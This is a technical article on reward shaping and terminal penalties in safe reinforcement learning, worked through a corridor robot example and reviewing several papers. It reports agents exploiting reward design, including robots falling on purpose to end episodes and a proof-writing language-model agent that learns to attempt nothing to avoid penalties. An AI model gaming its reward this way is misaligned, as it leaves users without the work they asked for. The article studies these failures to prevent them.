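Grześ finds the same fault in games with several agents. In one game, two players' moves together determine whether the final reward is 10, 9 or −10. If the −10 ending has a high enough potential (above 20, without discounting), reaching it becomes a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by changing only their own moves.

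Suppose a single robot starts 10 m from the goal and moves 1 m per step, and Φ is minus its distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting, the shaping rewards add up as follows.

| Behaviour | Usual final potential | Final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 0 + 10 = +10 | +10 |
| Crash 2 m from the goal | −2 + 10 = +8 | +10 |
| Idle until the time limit | −10 + 10 = 0 | +10 |

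With the usual potential, shaping puts the crash 8 points ahead of idling. Setting the final potential to zero gives all three behaviours the same 10 points from shaping, so the true reward alone determines their ranking.

The correction changes only the last step's reward. A robot that crashes while moving from 3 m to 2 m away receives 0 − (−3) = +3 for that step instead of +1, and the idle robot receives +10 on its last step. These rewards only bring the total up to what every other behaviour earns, though in a log they can look like a bonus for crashing.

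Grześ applies the zero rule to time limits too, which is correct if the learner or evaluator only adds up the rewards. A learner that bootstraps at a truncation should keep the usual potential. Its target includes an estimate of later value, and under shaping the correct estimate for s′ is lower by Φ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′) term in F. Setting that potential to zero would leave an error of −γΦ(s′) in the target, which for the idle robot would make the target at the time limit 9.9 points too high.

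Policy invariance also means that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged when that policy is unsafe. In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of steps left to the goal along the safe route, which is −30 at the start. With a final potential of zero, every undiscounted return rises by 30, to +25 for falling, 0 for the safe route and −70 for waiting. Falling still has the highest return, so the robot learns to fall, perhaps sooner than without shaping.

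A designer who forgets the zero rule could get a safer robot by accident. The edge of the stairwell is 34 steps from the goal, because the robot would have to retrace its four steps. If the bottom of the stairwell keeps a potential of −34, which acts as a terminal penalty, the fall returns −5 − 34 + 30 = −9 and the safe route now ranks first, at 0. A positive potential at a violation rewards it instead. Suppose the designer adds 40 to every potential and then sets only the goal's to zero. The bottom of the stairwell keeps a potential of +6, so the fall returns −5 + 6 − 10 = −9, while the safe route returns −30 + 0 − 10 = −40.

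### Step costs, progress rewards and alive bonuses

Most designers use simpler terms, without checking whether they are potential-based.

A per-step penalty favours the nearest ending, whether that is reaching the goal or falling down a stairwell. A fixed penalty gives the agent no reason to loiter, but one that rises with effort can, because standing still then incurs the smallest penalty. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* describes a legged robot that waited until the last moment for a related reason, and adds a penalty for stalling. It also uses a temporary shaping reward for any movement towards the target. Training removes this reward after a few iterations, so it helps the robot get started without constraining the final policy.

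A *progress reward* adds a fixed amount for each metre the agent moves towards the goal and subtracts the same amount for each metre it moves away. Without discounting, this is the same as the distance-based shaping above with the usual final potential, so it favours episodes that end close to the goal. An agent that crashes 2 m short of the goal gets a higher return than one that stays put. For the same reason, the distance-based driving reward gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway than to one that stayed parked.

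A progress reward causes loitering if it gives points for approaching the goal but doesn't deduct them for retreating. At 1 point per metre, a robot that alternates 1 m forward and 1 m back for 100 steps would collect 50 points, five times what it would earn by walking 10 m to the goal. Even if retreating loses as many points as approaching earns, discounting makes pacing back and forth slightly better than standing still. With γ = 0.99, gaining 1 point now and losing 1 on the next step is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The γ in the formula for F removes this advantage.

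Walking robots often have no goal position, only a commanded speed to match. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-legged robot a tracking reward proportional to

exp(−error² / 0.25)

where the error is the difference between the actual and commanded velocity in metres per second. If the command is 0.5 m/s and the robot stands still, it earns e⁻¹, or 37%, of the full tracking reward without risking a fall. It has a reason to loiter if walking would probably end the episode.

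*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports what may be an instance of this. With an exponential tracking reward alone, a robot remained timid and never crossed the obstacles in its way. A common remedy is to reward position or reaching a goal, but this robot had no odometry, so it could not measure how far it had travelled. The researchers instead added a bonus for each step on which its forward speed was within a band around the commanded speed.

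An alive bonus discourages any ending before the time limit, including good ones. As with the corridor's +1 per step, a large enough bonus makes the agent delay finishing the task, unless the reward for finishing is larger than what the agent could still collect by staying. This problem doesn't arise in a running task with no finish line, but the robot may learn to stand still instead of running.

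An ordinary alive bonus deters falling only because it leaves out the final shaping reward that policy invariance requires. In the formula for F, a constant potential of −b / (1 − γ) gives a shaping reward of b on every ordinary step. With b = 2 and γ = 0.99, the potential is −200. The zero rule then requires a shaping reward of 200 on the last step instead of 2, as though the agent went on collecting the bonus for ever. Every episode would have the same discounted shaping total of 200, however long it lasted, so the bonus would not affect the agent's choices.

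*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) removed the alive bonus from three standard simulated robots, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, so that the task reward would not "implicitly encode the safety objective". In these tasks, a fall counts as the safety violation and ends the episode. With the bonus, even an algorithm that ignores safety has a reason to stay upright, which makes it hard to see what a safety method adds. Without it, the task rewards forward movement and applies a small penalty to large actions.

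Thomas and colleagues' method learns a model of the robot's motion and uses it to look a few steps ahead, with a terminal penalty for unsafe states. They compared it with MBPO, which is the same method with the penalty set to zero, and with "MBPO+bonus", which is MBPO with the alive bonus put back. The second comparison should show whether an alive bonus can replace an explicit penalty. They plot the return of MBPO+bonus against its total violations, averaged over five training runs, but they give no numbers for it and never discuss the result. They report that MBPO learned efficiently but had more violations than their method. The paper therefore supports adding some safety term, but it does not establish that a penalty works better than a bonus.

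### Keeping the reward from going negative

A legged robot's reward usually includes many penalties, such as those for jerky movement, high motor torque and knocks to the legs. Rudin and colleagues add up nine terms. Perfect tracking of speed and turning adds 1.5 points per second, and vertical movement subtracts 4 times the squared vertical speed, so bouncing at 0.61 m/s cancels the entire tracking reward. An episode ends when the robot's body touches the ground. An untrained robot could easily get a negative reward on most steps, and would then gain by falling and ending the episode, as Yang and colleagues' robot did.

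*Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes this pattern. The average reward started very low and rose to around zero, while the average episode length started high and dropped to almost nothing. The robot thrashed its legs and hit the ground as soon as it appeared. The post doesn't identify the cause. A termination incentive would produce those curves, but so might a fault in the robot's motor settings, since any robot that falls at once has little time to collect penalties.

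One fix is to replace any negative total with zero:

r = max(sum of all terms, 0)

In Robotic Systems Lab's *legged_gym*, the code that Rudin and colleagues released, a robot's reward is the sum of all the terms the designer has switched on. LeggedGym-Ex is a framework based on that code, and its guide *Developing Custom Reward Functions* shows how the option "only_positive_rewards" clips negative sums to zero. The option is on by default in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*. With clipping, no step can earn less than the zero reward that follows termination, so the robot can't increase its total reward by ending the episode early.

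Clipping removes the difference in reward between a bad step and a terrible one. Totals of −0.1 and −50 both become zero, and once the total is below zero, further penalties have no effect. If a robot's total is negative whatever it does, the clipped reward gives no indication of which movements were less bad.

Clipping can also reverse the ranking of two gaits. Suppose one earns +0.5 on every step, and the other alternates between +2 and −3. Their average rewards are +0.5 and −0.5 before clipping but +0.5 and +1 after it, so the robot learns the worse gait. Clipping also weakens safety penalties. A collision penalty of 100 inside the sum can cancel no more than the positive reward the robot earned on that step, so occasional violent steps reduce its total reward only a little.

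A terminal penalty would disappear in the same way, so the designer has to apply it after clipping. In LeggedGym-Ex, the code that collects the reward terms skips the "termination" term, so that term stays out of the clipped sum. In the corridor, where every step has a reward of −1, clipping turns all three returns into zero. The robot then no longer gains by falling, but it gains nothing by reaching the goal either until the designer adds a reward for arriving.

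*Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains controllers for robots of many shapes, uses two small alive bonuses to soften this effect. One is inside the clip, where it helps to offset the penalties. The other is outside:

r = max(tracking + bonus − penalties, 0) + bonus

At full strength, each bonus is worth 0.05 points per second, compared with up to 3 for perfect tracking. Even on a step that the clip reduces to zero, the robot earns slightly more by staying up than by falling. A coefficient between 0 and 1 scales the bonuses and all the penalties, so the penalties can be mild while the robot is still learning to move.

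A different fix multiplies instead of adding:

r = positive reward × exp(−penalties)

*RL + Model-based Control* (2023) uses a reward of this kind for a legged robot whose episodes end when it collapses. The reward is the product of two scores, one for imitating a reference motion and one for regularising the movement, both built from exponential functions. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplies a survival reward of 0 or 1 by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the robot uses more energy and torque.

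The table shows what happens to a step with a positive reward of 1 as the penalties increase.

| Penalties | Plain sum | Clipped sum | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 5 | −4 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 50 | −49 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

The exponential factor keeps the steps in the right order, but the differences soon become too small to learn from. It also makes the effect of a penalty depend on how well the robot is doing. One unit of penalty removes 0.63 points from a step worth 1, but only 0.063 from a step worth 0.1. A robot that tracks its command badly can therefore be rough with its motors or surroundings and lose almost no reward.

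Both fixes keep rewards at or above zero, so they favour long episodes and bring back the risk of loitering. *An Adaptable Approach* limits that risk by ending an episode when the robot's centre of mass strays too far from a reference trajectory. If the robot stood still while the reference moved on, the episode would presumably end soon.

Positive rewards also make it harmful to mistake a time limit for a real ending. Rudin and colleagues found that bootstrapping at time limits raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20%.

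### Changing the optimum on purpose

Policy invariance is useful only if the true reward already ranks the safe policy first. In the corridor it doesn't, so a safety term has to change the optimal policy to help. Hao's artificial potential field did this for the robot arm. Despite its name, the field is a penalty for being near a pillar, not a difference between potentials. If Hao had used this field as the potential Φ in the formula for F, the arm's best policy would still have been to pass close to the pillars.

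Designers are usually advised not to reward behaviour merely because they expect it to work. Knox and colleagues cite two standard textbooks for this advice and summarize it as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". One of the driving papers they review penalizes lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. A crash penalty fits the advice, since a crash is an outcome. A penalty for driving close to other cars is harder to classify. If only contact matters, the penalty is a hint about how to avoid it. If the designer wants a margin because other cars may swerve, the margin is part of the goal and belongs in the true reward or the cost, where others can see it and dispute its size.

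Knox and colleagues recommend defining any remaining shaping separately from the true reward and reporting both returns. They also recommend using the true return as the main measure for evaluating trained policies where possible. They warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, without the designer noticing.

In the 10 m example, suppose the true reward is +1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the designer forgot the zero rule. A robot that learns to crash 2 m from the goal raises its shaped return from 0 to 7, out of a possible 11, while its true return drops from 0 to −1. Someone who saw only the shaped return would think the robot was most of the way to success.

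Setting the final potential to zero corrects the ranking, with 11 points for arriving, 10 for idling and 9 for crashing. The shaped return is still a poor score to publish, because it includes the distance from the start to the goal. A robot that starts 20 m away and crashes gets 19 points, while one that starts 10 m away and arrives gets 11.

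## How large a terminal penalty must be

Shaping that preserves the optimal policy leaves the corridor robot falling down the stairwell, so the designer has to change the true reward, usually by adding a terminal penalty of P points for a fall. This lowers the return from falling to −5 − P. How large P must be depends on what the robot would do instead of falling.

The penalty must exceed 25 for the fall to return less than the safe route (−30), and 95 for it to return less than waiting for the time limit (−100). With P = 50, the fall returns −55. A robot that knows the safe route will take it, but an untrained robot that would otherwise wander until time runs out gets a higher return by falling, and may never discover the safe route.

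A penalty can also be large enough at the start of the corridor and too small elsewhere. With P = 30, the best policy from the start is to walk to the goal, but a robot at the edge of the stairwell still scores higher by jumping, because the termination incentive there is 33 points. The penalty must be above 33 for the best policy to be safe from every position.

If γ = 0.99 and the learner treats the time limit as a truncation, the thresholds at the start become about 22 for the safe route and 99 for waiting. Without discounting, no finite penalty could make falling worse than waiting forever.

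### A bound from the range of rewards

Designers rarely know the return of every alternative, though we do in the corridor example. Thomas and colleagues instead derive a sufficient penalty from the discount factor, the lowest and highest reward per step, and how long a violation takes to occur once it is unavoidable.

Their example of an unavoidable violation is a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop in time. The car has not hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. They call such a state *irrecoverable* and assume that a violation follows within H steps. For the car, H is at most the number of steps it needs to stop.

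After a violation, the agent enters an absorbing state with a reward of −C per step, instead of the usual zero. The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. At best, the agent that acts unsafely earns r_max for H steps and then −C for ever:

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

The agent that acts safely can remain safe for ever, and at worst earns r_min on every step:

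r_min / (1 − γ)

If the first value is below the second, every unsafe action is worse than every safe one. Both have the same denominator, so the condition is r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min, which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the per-step penalty C must exceed 1 / 0.99^10, or about 1.106. A reward of −1.106 at every step forever has a discounted sum of −1.106 / (1 − 0.99), so a single terminal value of about −111 has the same effect.

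The proof does not count the r_max that the agent can also earn on the unsafe action itself, before the H steps begin, so the exponent should strictly be H + 1. This raises the single penalty from 111 to about 112.

Every reward in the corridor is −1, so r_max and r_min are equal and the first term is zero. C must exceed 1 whatever H is, so each step at the bottom of the stairwell must be worse than a step in the corridor. The equivalent single value is −100 at the bottom, or a penalty of 99 if the designer applies it one step earlier, along with the reward for the last move.

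When rewards vary, the required penalty depends heavily on the discount factor γ. The table gives the smallest single penalty, C / (1 − γ), for rewards between −1 and 0.

| Steps to an unavoidable violation (H) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 111 | 1,010 |
| 50 | 1,940 | 165 | 1,051 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 273 | 1,105 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 discounts a penalty 100 steps away to almost nothing, so the penalty has to be enormous. With γ = 0.999, the penalty keeps most of its value, but future step costs also add up to about 1,000 points, and the penalty has to outweigh them.

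### Raising the penalty in practice

The bound assumes deterministic dynamics, a known range of rewards and a known H. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), estimates the range from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far and recalculates C after every episode, so C can be too small until the agent has encountered the extremes. The researchers tried 5 and 10 for H and found 10 slightly better.

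SMBPO must also learn how the robot moves. The researchers prove a version of their result for a model that predicts a set of possible next states, provided the set always contains the true next state and the agent assumes the worst state in it. Assuming the worst seemed to hamper exploration, so the algorithm they tested averages over several learned models instead and doesn't have this guarantee.

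The experiments with SMBPO used Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, again without the alive bonus, and a simulated cheetah whose head must not touch the ground. SMBPO matched or beat the returns of four safety algorithms that learn no model of the robot, and it had far fewer violations during training. Some of that advantage may come from the learned model rather than the penalty.

A second experiment separates the two by fixing C at different values and keeping the rest of the algorithm unchanged. A larger C led to substantially fewer violations, but the return rose more slowly. The bound does not capture this trade-off, because it applies only to the policy an agent would have after learning perfectly.

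### When a larger penalty does no harm

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in theory, a very large penalty can prevent violations without distorting the task. The proof uses the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. For any task with deterministic dynamics and a bounded time to failure outside the kernel, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe. These policies are also the best of all the safe ones, and both properties hold for every larger penalty.

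A policy that never fails never incurs the terminal penalty P. Raising P from 100 to 100,000 in the corridor therefore lowers the value of falling but does not change the value of the safe route (−30) or of waiting (−100).

For discrete time steps, their threshold is

p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / (1 − γ) + Δ / γ − V_min] / γᵀ

Here T is the longest the agent can take to fail after leaving the kernel, and R is the highest reward available outside it. Δ is the best reward for an action that leaves the kernel minus the worst reward for one that stays inside. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel if the agent acts as well as it safely can. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, γ = 0.99, T = 10 and V_min is −100, the threshold is about 111.7, the same as Thomas and colleagues' bound with the exponent corrected.

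The two results differ when the agent can do better than collect the worst reward forever. In the corridor, the robot can reach the goal from anywhere in at most 34 steps, so V_min is about −28.9 and a penalty of 29 is enough. Thomas and colleagues' bound gives 100 because it allows for a robot that never reaches the goal. The smaller penalty makes the optimal policy safe, but a robot that hasn't yet learned to reach the goal would still get a higher return by falling.

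Massiani and colleagues illustrate the effect of delay with a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and earns 1 point per unit of time while falling off the ledge. With their settings, the threshold penalty is about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, 13.7 if it takes two and 39 if it takes three. They recommend penalizing the earliest of several linked failures, so the robot should be penalized at the ledge instead of when it hits the floor.

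Their second example, a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, shows how much the required penalty depends on the other rewards. When the satellite earned a point only for holding its target position, any penalty above zero was enough. A reward for being near the target at any speed raised the required penalty to 111, because the satellite could collect it while speeding towards failure. A reward function that instead subtracted points for high speed and thruster use needed a penalty of 136, although these deductions never exceeded 2 points per step. Like the deductions for each step in the corridor, they make safe states less valuable, so the penalty for failure has to be larger.

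### When every useful action carries some risk

The guarantees so far assume that the robot can be sure of staying safe. Suppose instead that it slips on some attempts at the safe route and falls after five steps, with probability f. The expected return of trying is then

f(−5 − P) + (1 − f)(−30)

Waiting carries no risk and returns −100. Setting the two equal gives the penalty above which the robot does better to wait:

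P = 70 / f + 25

If the robot falls in 3% of attempts, this ceiling is about 2,358. Below it, the robot walks and accepts the 3% risk. Above it, the robot stays where it is and never does its job. No penalty produces a robot that arrives without any risk, because no such policy exists and a penalty can only change which of the available policies ranks first. If waiting were risky too, say because people might bump into the robot, even an infinite penalty would not bring the risk to zero. (Knox and colleagues' indifference point is the same calculation, solved for the probability instead of the penalty.)

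Thomas and colleagues run into this problem when they sketch an extension of their bound to random dynamics. They call an action safe if the agent can keep the probability of ever having a violation below a threshold p. After any riskier action, they assume a violation follows within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty C requires qγᴴ > p. But they note that q cannot exceed p, and γᴴ is less than 1, so for rewards between −1 and 0 no finite C meets the condition. The difficulty is that an action just under the threshold can be almost as risky as one just over it, so the penalty lowers the value of both by nearly the same amount.

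Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold under random disturbances if there are states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If no such states exist, they recommend a limit on risk and expect a failure penalty to lead to worse policies.

However, a fixed penalty is a poor way to enforce such a limit. Suppose the designer of the corridor without slips will tolerate deliberate falls in 5% of runs. With P below 25 the robot always falls, and with P above 25 it never does. At exactly 25, the fall and the safe route both return −30, so falling in 0%, 5% or 100% of runs is equally good. Massiani and colleagues prove the same point with a two-action example in which the best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. Only a penalty of 10 makes that policy optimal, but it also makes every other policy optimal.

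### Letting the agent estimate the penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for unavoidable risk by defining a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state. They study undiscounted tasks and consider only policies that are certain to reach some ending, which rules out waiting for ever. Their *Minmax penalty* is meant to be the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe. It replaces the ordinary reward when the agent enters an unsafe state:

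unsafe reward = min{r_min, (r_min − r_max) × D / K}

D is the *diameter*, the longest expected time to reach an ending from any state under any of these policies. K is the *controllability*, a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of policies, we find the largest difference between their chances of ending safely from the same state. K is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. It is close to 0 when chance decides nearly everything.

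The formula compares the ordinary reward the agent can lose by acting safely with the expected penalty it avoids. Switching to a safer policy loses at most about (r_max − r_min) × D in ordinary rewards. It also lowers the probability of a violation by at least K at the state where the two policies differ most, which reduces the expected penalty by at least K times the penalty. The safer policy scores higher when this reduction is larger than the lost reward.

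The proof works only if r_max is at least zero, so for the corridor we set r_max to 0. With D = 34 and K = 1, the unsafe reward is −34, which equals the ordinary reward of −1 minus the penalty of 33 needed at the edge of the stairwell. If randomness reduced K to 0.1, the unsafe reward would be −340.

The formula isn't always this accurate. The 2023 paper also states that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy, whatever the task's other rewards. That is false if the corridor task gives +50 for reaching the goal. The formula then gives an unsafe reward of −1,734, but the robot needs no penalty, because walking to the goal from the edge returns +17 and falling returns −1. Read literally, the definition of K gives zero whenever two policies take different routes that are equally safe, although the paper uses K = 1 in deterministic tasks.

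In a later version of *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) replace the exact formula with a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty. They also prove that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem.

The learning algorithm does not use D or K. It sets the unsafe reward to the lowest state value the agent has estimated so far minus the highest, or to the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule and points out that it adds no setting for the designer to tune.

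In the corridor, this penalty would grow in steps. Suppose the robot starts by falling with the ordinary rewards and learns that the start is worth −5. The highest estimate is 0, so the next falls have an unsafe reward of −5 and return −9. The unsafe reward then drops to −9, −13 and so on, until it reaches −29, where a fall returns −33 and the safe route ranks first. A robot that had not found the safe route would keep falling until the fall was worse than waiting. The robot therefore falls repeatedly under penalties that are too small before the rule reaches one that is large enough. Because the algorithm always keeps its lowest estimate, a single value that is far too low early in training would also inflate the penalty permanently.

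Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algorithm in a grid with a lava square, where a random action replaced the agent's choice 25% of the time. Small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The agent learned a larger penalty when its movements were more random.

They then modified a Safety Gym navigation task so that hitting a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared TRPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, with two constrained algorithms given a cost limit of zero, and with TRPO using the learned penalty. Over ten training runs, the first three earned similar returns and had high failure rates. Their episodes were short, and the researchers conclude that these algorithms had learned to collect reward quickly on routes likely to end in a collision. TRPO with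 the learned penalty failed far less often but earned the lowest return of the four.

The results come from simple robots and tasks in which a violation ends the episode. The method also treats all violations as equally bad. In the researchers' example, breaking a vase is penalized as heavily as hitting a baby. They suggest scaling the penalty by severity but have not tested it.

### Charging for the unused steps

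When an episode has a fixed maximum length, the designer can remove the incentive to end it early without estimating anything. The designer sets the penalty slightly above what the agent would have lost by using up the remaining steps.

*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (Bakker, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) uses such a penalty for an agent that tunes the design of equipment such as antennas and particle detectors. The agent loses 1 point each time it calls an accurate but slow simulator, and nothing when it uses a fast approximation instead. An episode succeeds when the design is good enough, and fails after 1,000 steps or L simulator calls, where L is usually 50. Without a penalty for failure, an agent could get the maximum return of zero by never calling the simulator, even if it never finished the design.

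If the agent has made l calls when the episode fails, the penalty is

(L − l) + 1

An agent that makes 12 calls and then runs out of time loses 12 points for the calls and 39 as a penalty, a total of 51. An agent that fails without making any calls loses all 51 as a penalty, and one that fails after making all 50 calls loses 50 for the calls and 1 as a penalty. Every failure therefore returns −51, while the worst possible success returns −50.

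For the corridor, the designer would count steps instead of calls. The penalty for a fall after t steps would be (100 − t) + 1 points, so the return is −101 whether the agent falls after 5 steps or 90. Subtracting the same extra point at the time limit also gives −101 for waiting, and the safe route stays at −30. A designer who considers a fall worse than running out of time can increase the penalty for falling.

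This amounts to an absorbing state with a reward of −1 per step instead of zero. If rewards vary, the designer has to set the penalty to the worst possible reward times the number of unused steps, or the agent may still gain by stopping early. The agent also needs to observe how much of the budget remains, as Bakker and colleagues' agent does. That agent did not discount rewards. With γ = 0.99, the fall after 5 steps would return about −97 and waiting about −64, so discounting makes an early fall worse than waiting.

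Giving all failures the same return is a drawback early in training. Every episode scores −101 until the robot first reaches the goal, so the return doesn't distinguish failures that came close from those that didn't.

### What an overlarge penalty costs

A huge penalty would also be safe in theory and would spare the designer these calculations, but larger penalties slowed learning in the experiments with both SMBPO and the lava grid. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical problems, and recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough.

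Neural networks cause part of the trouble. The proof that a larger penalty is harmless relies on the values of safe states staying the same when the values of unsafe ones fall. A network uses the same parameters for both, so a change to one can disturb the other. If a crash in the corridor is worth −10,000, a 1% error in that estimate is 100 points, more than the 70 that separate the safe route from waiting. If such errors spread to nearby safe states, the estimates no longer show which of the robot's safe options is better. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety with such approximations.

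Large penalties can also fail to prevent violations. Saunders and colleagues' Atari agents still died occasionally under a penalty that outweighed any possible score, and most of Hao's robot arms were too close to the pillars even under the largest collision penalty. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more general obstacle, which is that as a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer examples of violations, so the agent gets worse at estimating which states are safe and becomes less safe as a result.

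One possible remedy is to combine the penalty with *entropy regularization*, a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani et al., 2025) shows that penalties can then approximate a strict safety constraint as closely as the designer wants, and reports that the resulting policies handle disturbances better.

### Penalties that teach an agent to do nothing

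As with the driving rewards, a penalty that suits a skilled robot may stop a beginner from trying. By the formula 70 / f + 25, a beginner that falls in 20% of its attempts at the safe route does better to wait once the penalty exceeds 375. The penalty must be between 95 and 375 to keep this beginner from either falling on purpose or standing still. The upper limit rises as the robot improves, reaching about 70,000 at one fall per 1,000 attempts. No penalty suits a robot that falls every time, because both limits are then 95.

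A reward for success widens this range. If reaching the goal earns 100 points, the robot that falls in 20% of attempts keeps trying unless the penalty exceeds 775, and the lower limit stays at 95.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a language-model agent with 30 billion parameters to write mathematical proofs that a computer program checks step by step. In the version where the only training signal was a penalty for each step the checker rejected, task success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. An agent that attempts nothing makes no errors, so it gets the best possible score without proving anything. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*.

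Adding a reward for progress to the penalty did not reliably prevent collapse. Two of three runs still collapsed, while the third reached perfect success. With the three training signals that had no penalty, the agent kept working in every run. Three runs per signal are too few to estimate how often a penalty causes collapse, and the researchers report only the pattern, not precise sizes.

The same problem can arise even when the designer rewards success. Li and Shi's training method runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, as can happen early in training on a hard task, the reward for success is the same for all of them and gives no basis for favoring one over another. The penalty may then be the only training signal left.

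Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking none. They also pair each penalty with a reward for the correct alternative and show the agent a few examples of good behaviour early in training. With these measures and a reward for success, a smaller model working at the command line averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 when trained on success alone. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it had not become safer by doing less. Both versions solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so it is unclear whether the penalty would work as well for an agent that usually succeeds.

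## Cutting off future reward when a constraint is broken

A terminal penalty has to be the right size, and no size works for a robot that falls on every attempt. Some methods instead deter the agent by cutting off its future reward when it breaks a constraint. *DeepMimic* already did this, giving a character zero reward for the rest of the attempt once it fell. The cutoff deters the agent only if the forfeited reward is positive.

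*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), a paper on teaching agents to follow norms, includes an early version of this method in its list of possible feedback rules: "Stop all future rewards (assign a value of 0)" after a violation. This rule would change nothing in the corridor, because every reward after a fall is already zero.

### The Early Terminated MDP

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) aim to replace a constrained problem with an unconstrained one that any reinforcement-learning algorithm could solve. They start from a CMDP with a fixed horizon of H steps and a limit C on the total cost. They add a running total of the cost to the state, and they add one absorbing state to the set of states. The transitions and rewards stay the same while the total is at or below C. Once it exceeds C, the agent enters the absorbing state and receives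 a termination reward, r_e. The result is the *Early Terminated MDP* (ET-MDP).

The paper's main claim is that the two problems have the same best policy if r_e is low enough. The proof is short. A policy that respects the limit never reaches the absorbing state, so its return is the same in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit at step h collects its rewards up to h and then r_e. If r_e is low enough, that sum is below the return of the best safe policy, so the best policy overall must be safe.

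This is the same as the terminal penalty, so in the corridor with C = 0, r_e must be below −25. However, the paper's proof and published algorithm add r_e once, while its formal definition adds it on every remaining step. Under that definition, a fall after five steps would incur r_e another 95 times, so any value below about −0.26 would be enough.

The proof also assumes that nothing happens by chance and that every run must respect the limit, whereas a CMDP normally limits the average cost. If the corridor's designer tolerates one fall in twenty runs, the CMDP permits occasional falls, but the ET-MDP still punishes each one with r_e. An r_e low enough to prevent deliberate falls could also keep the robot from trying a slightly slippery route.

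Sun and colleagues argue that termination saves experience too, because the agent never has to learn how to act in unsafe states. They measure this by *regret*, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. For small deterministic problems, they conclude that the worst-case regret without termination is larger by a factor of at least

number of states / (number of states − number of unsafe states + 1)

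If 40 of 100 states are unsafe, the factor is 100/61, or about 1.6. The comparison is biased in favor of termination, because the worst case for the constrained problem comes from an example where the constraint rules nothing out.

### Lava, budgets and a shortcut

Termination can also slow learning. An agent whose episodes keep ending in lava near the start sees little of the rest of the maze. Sun and colleagues therefore gave TD3, a standard algorithm, an extra network that summarises the last few steps, to help it cope with rarely visited states. With termination and this network, the agent succeeded in ten out of ten trials on an easy maze and eight out of ten on a hard one. Plain TD3 succeeded in two out of ten on each. Of two constrained algorithms, CPO succeeded in four trials on the easy maze and none on the hard one, while PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in three and one. Because the best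 method combined termination with the extra network, these figures don't show how much termination alone contributed.

The mazes also show why r_e matters. Each step away from the target had a reward of −0.1, and an episode lasted 32 steps, so an agent that never found the target lost 3.2 points. If stepping into lava had ended the episode with r_e = 0, that agent would have scored higher by stepping into it immediately, as in the corridor. The researchers set r_e to −10, which made stepping into lava much worse than wandering until the episode ended. In their other tasks they used −1, and found that lower values produced more cautious policies, with less cost and less reward. In theory, every low enough value should lead to the same best policy.

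When the limit C is above zero, the agent needs its remaining budget and time as inputs. OmniSafe's early-terminated algorithms end the episode only when the budget is used up, which is why so many of their costs were exactly 25.00. Sun and colleagues mostly used a shortcut, ending the episode at the first cost, even in tasks with a budget of 25 or 50. In a test with a simulated car, the shortcut led to lower cost and higher reward than tracking the budget.

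The shortcut fails if the task can't be done without some cost. In the researchers' counterexample, a costly strip surrounds the agent's starting point, and the budget allows one crossing. The shortcut ends the episode whenever the agent crosses, so the agent never learns what to do on the other side.

### Lowering the ending or raising the steps

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) describes the condition for early termination differently. Citing a later workshop paper by most of the same researchers, it states that the learned policy will satisfy the constraints if the lowest reward is high enough, and that a designer can raise it enough by adding a constant to the reward.

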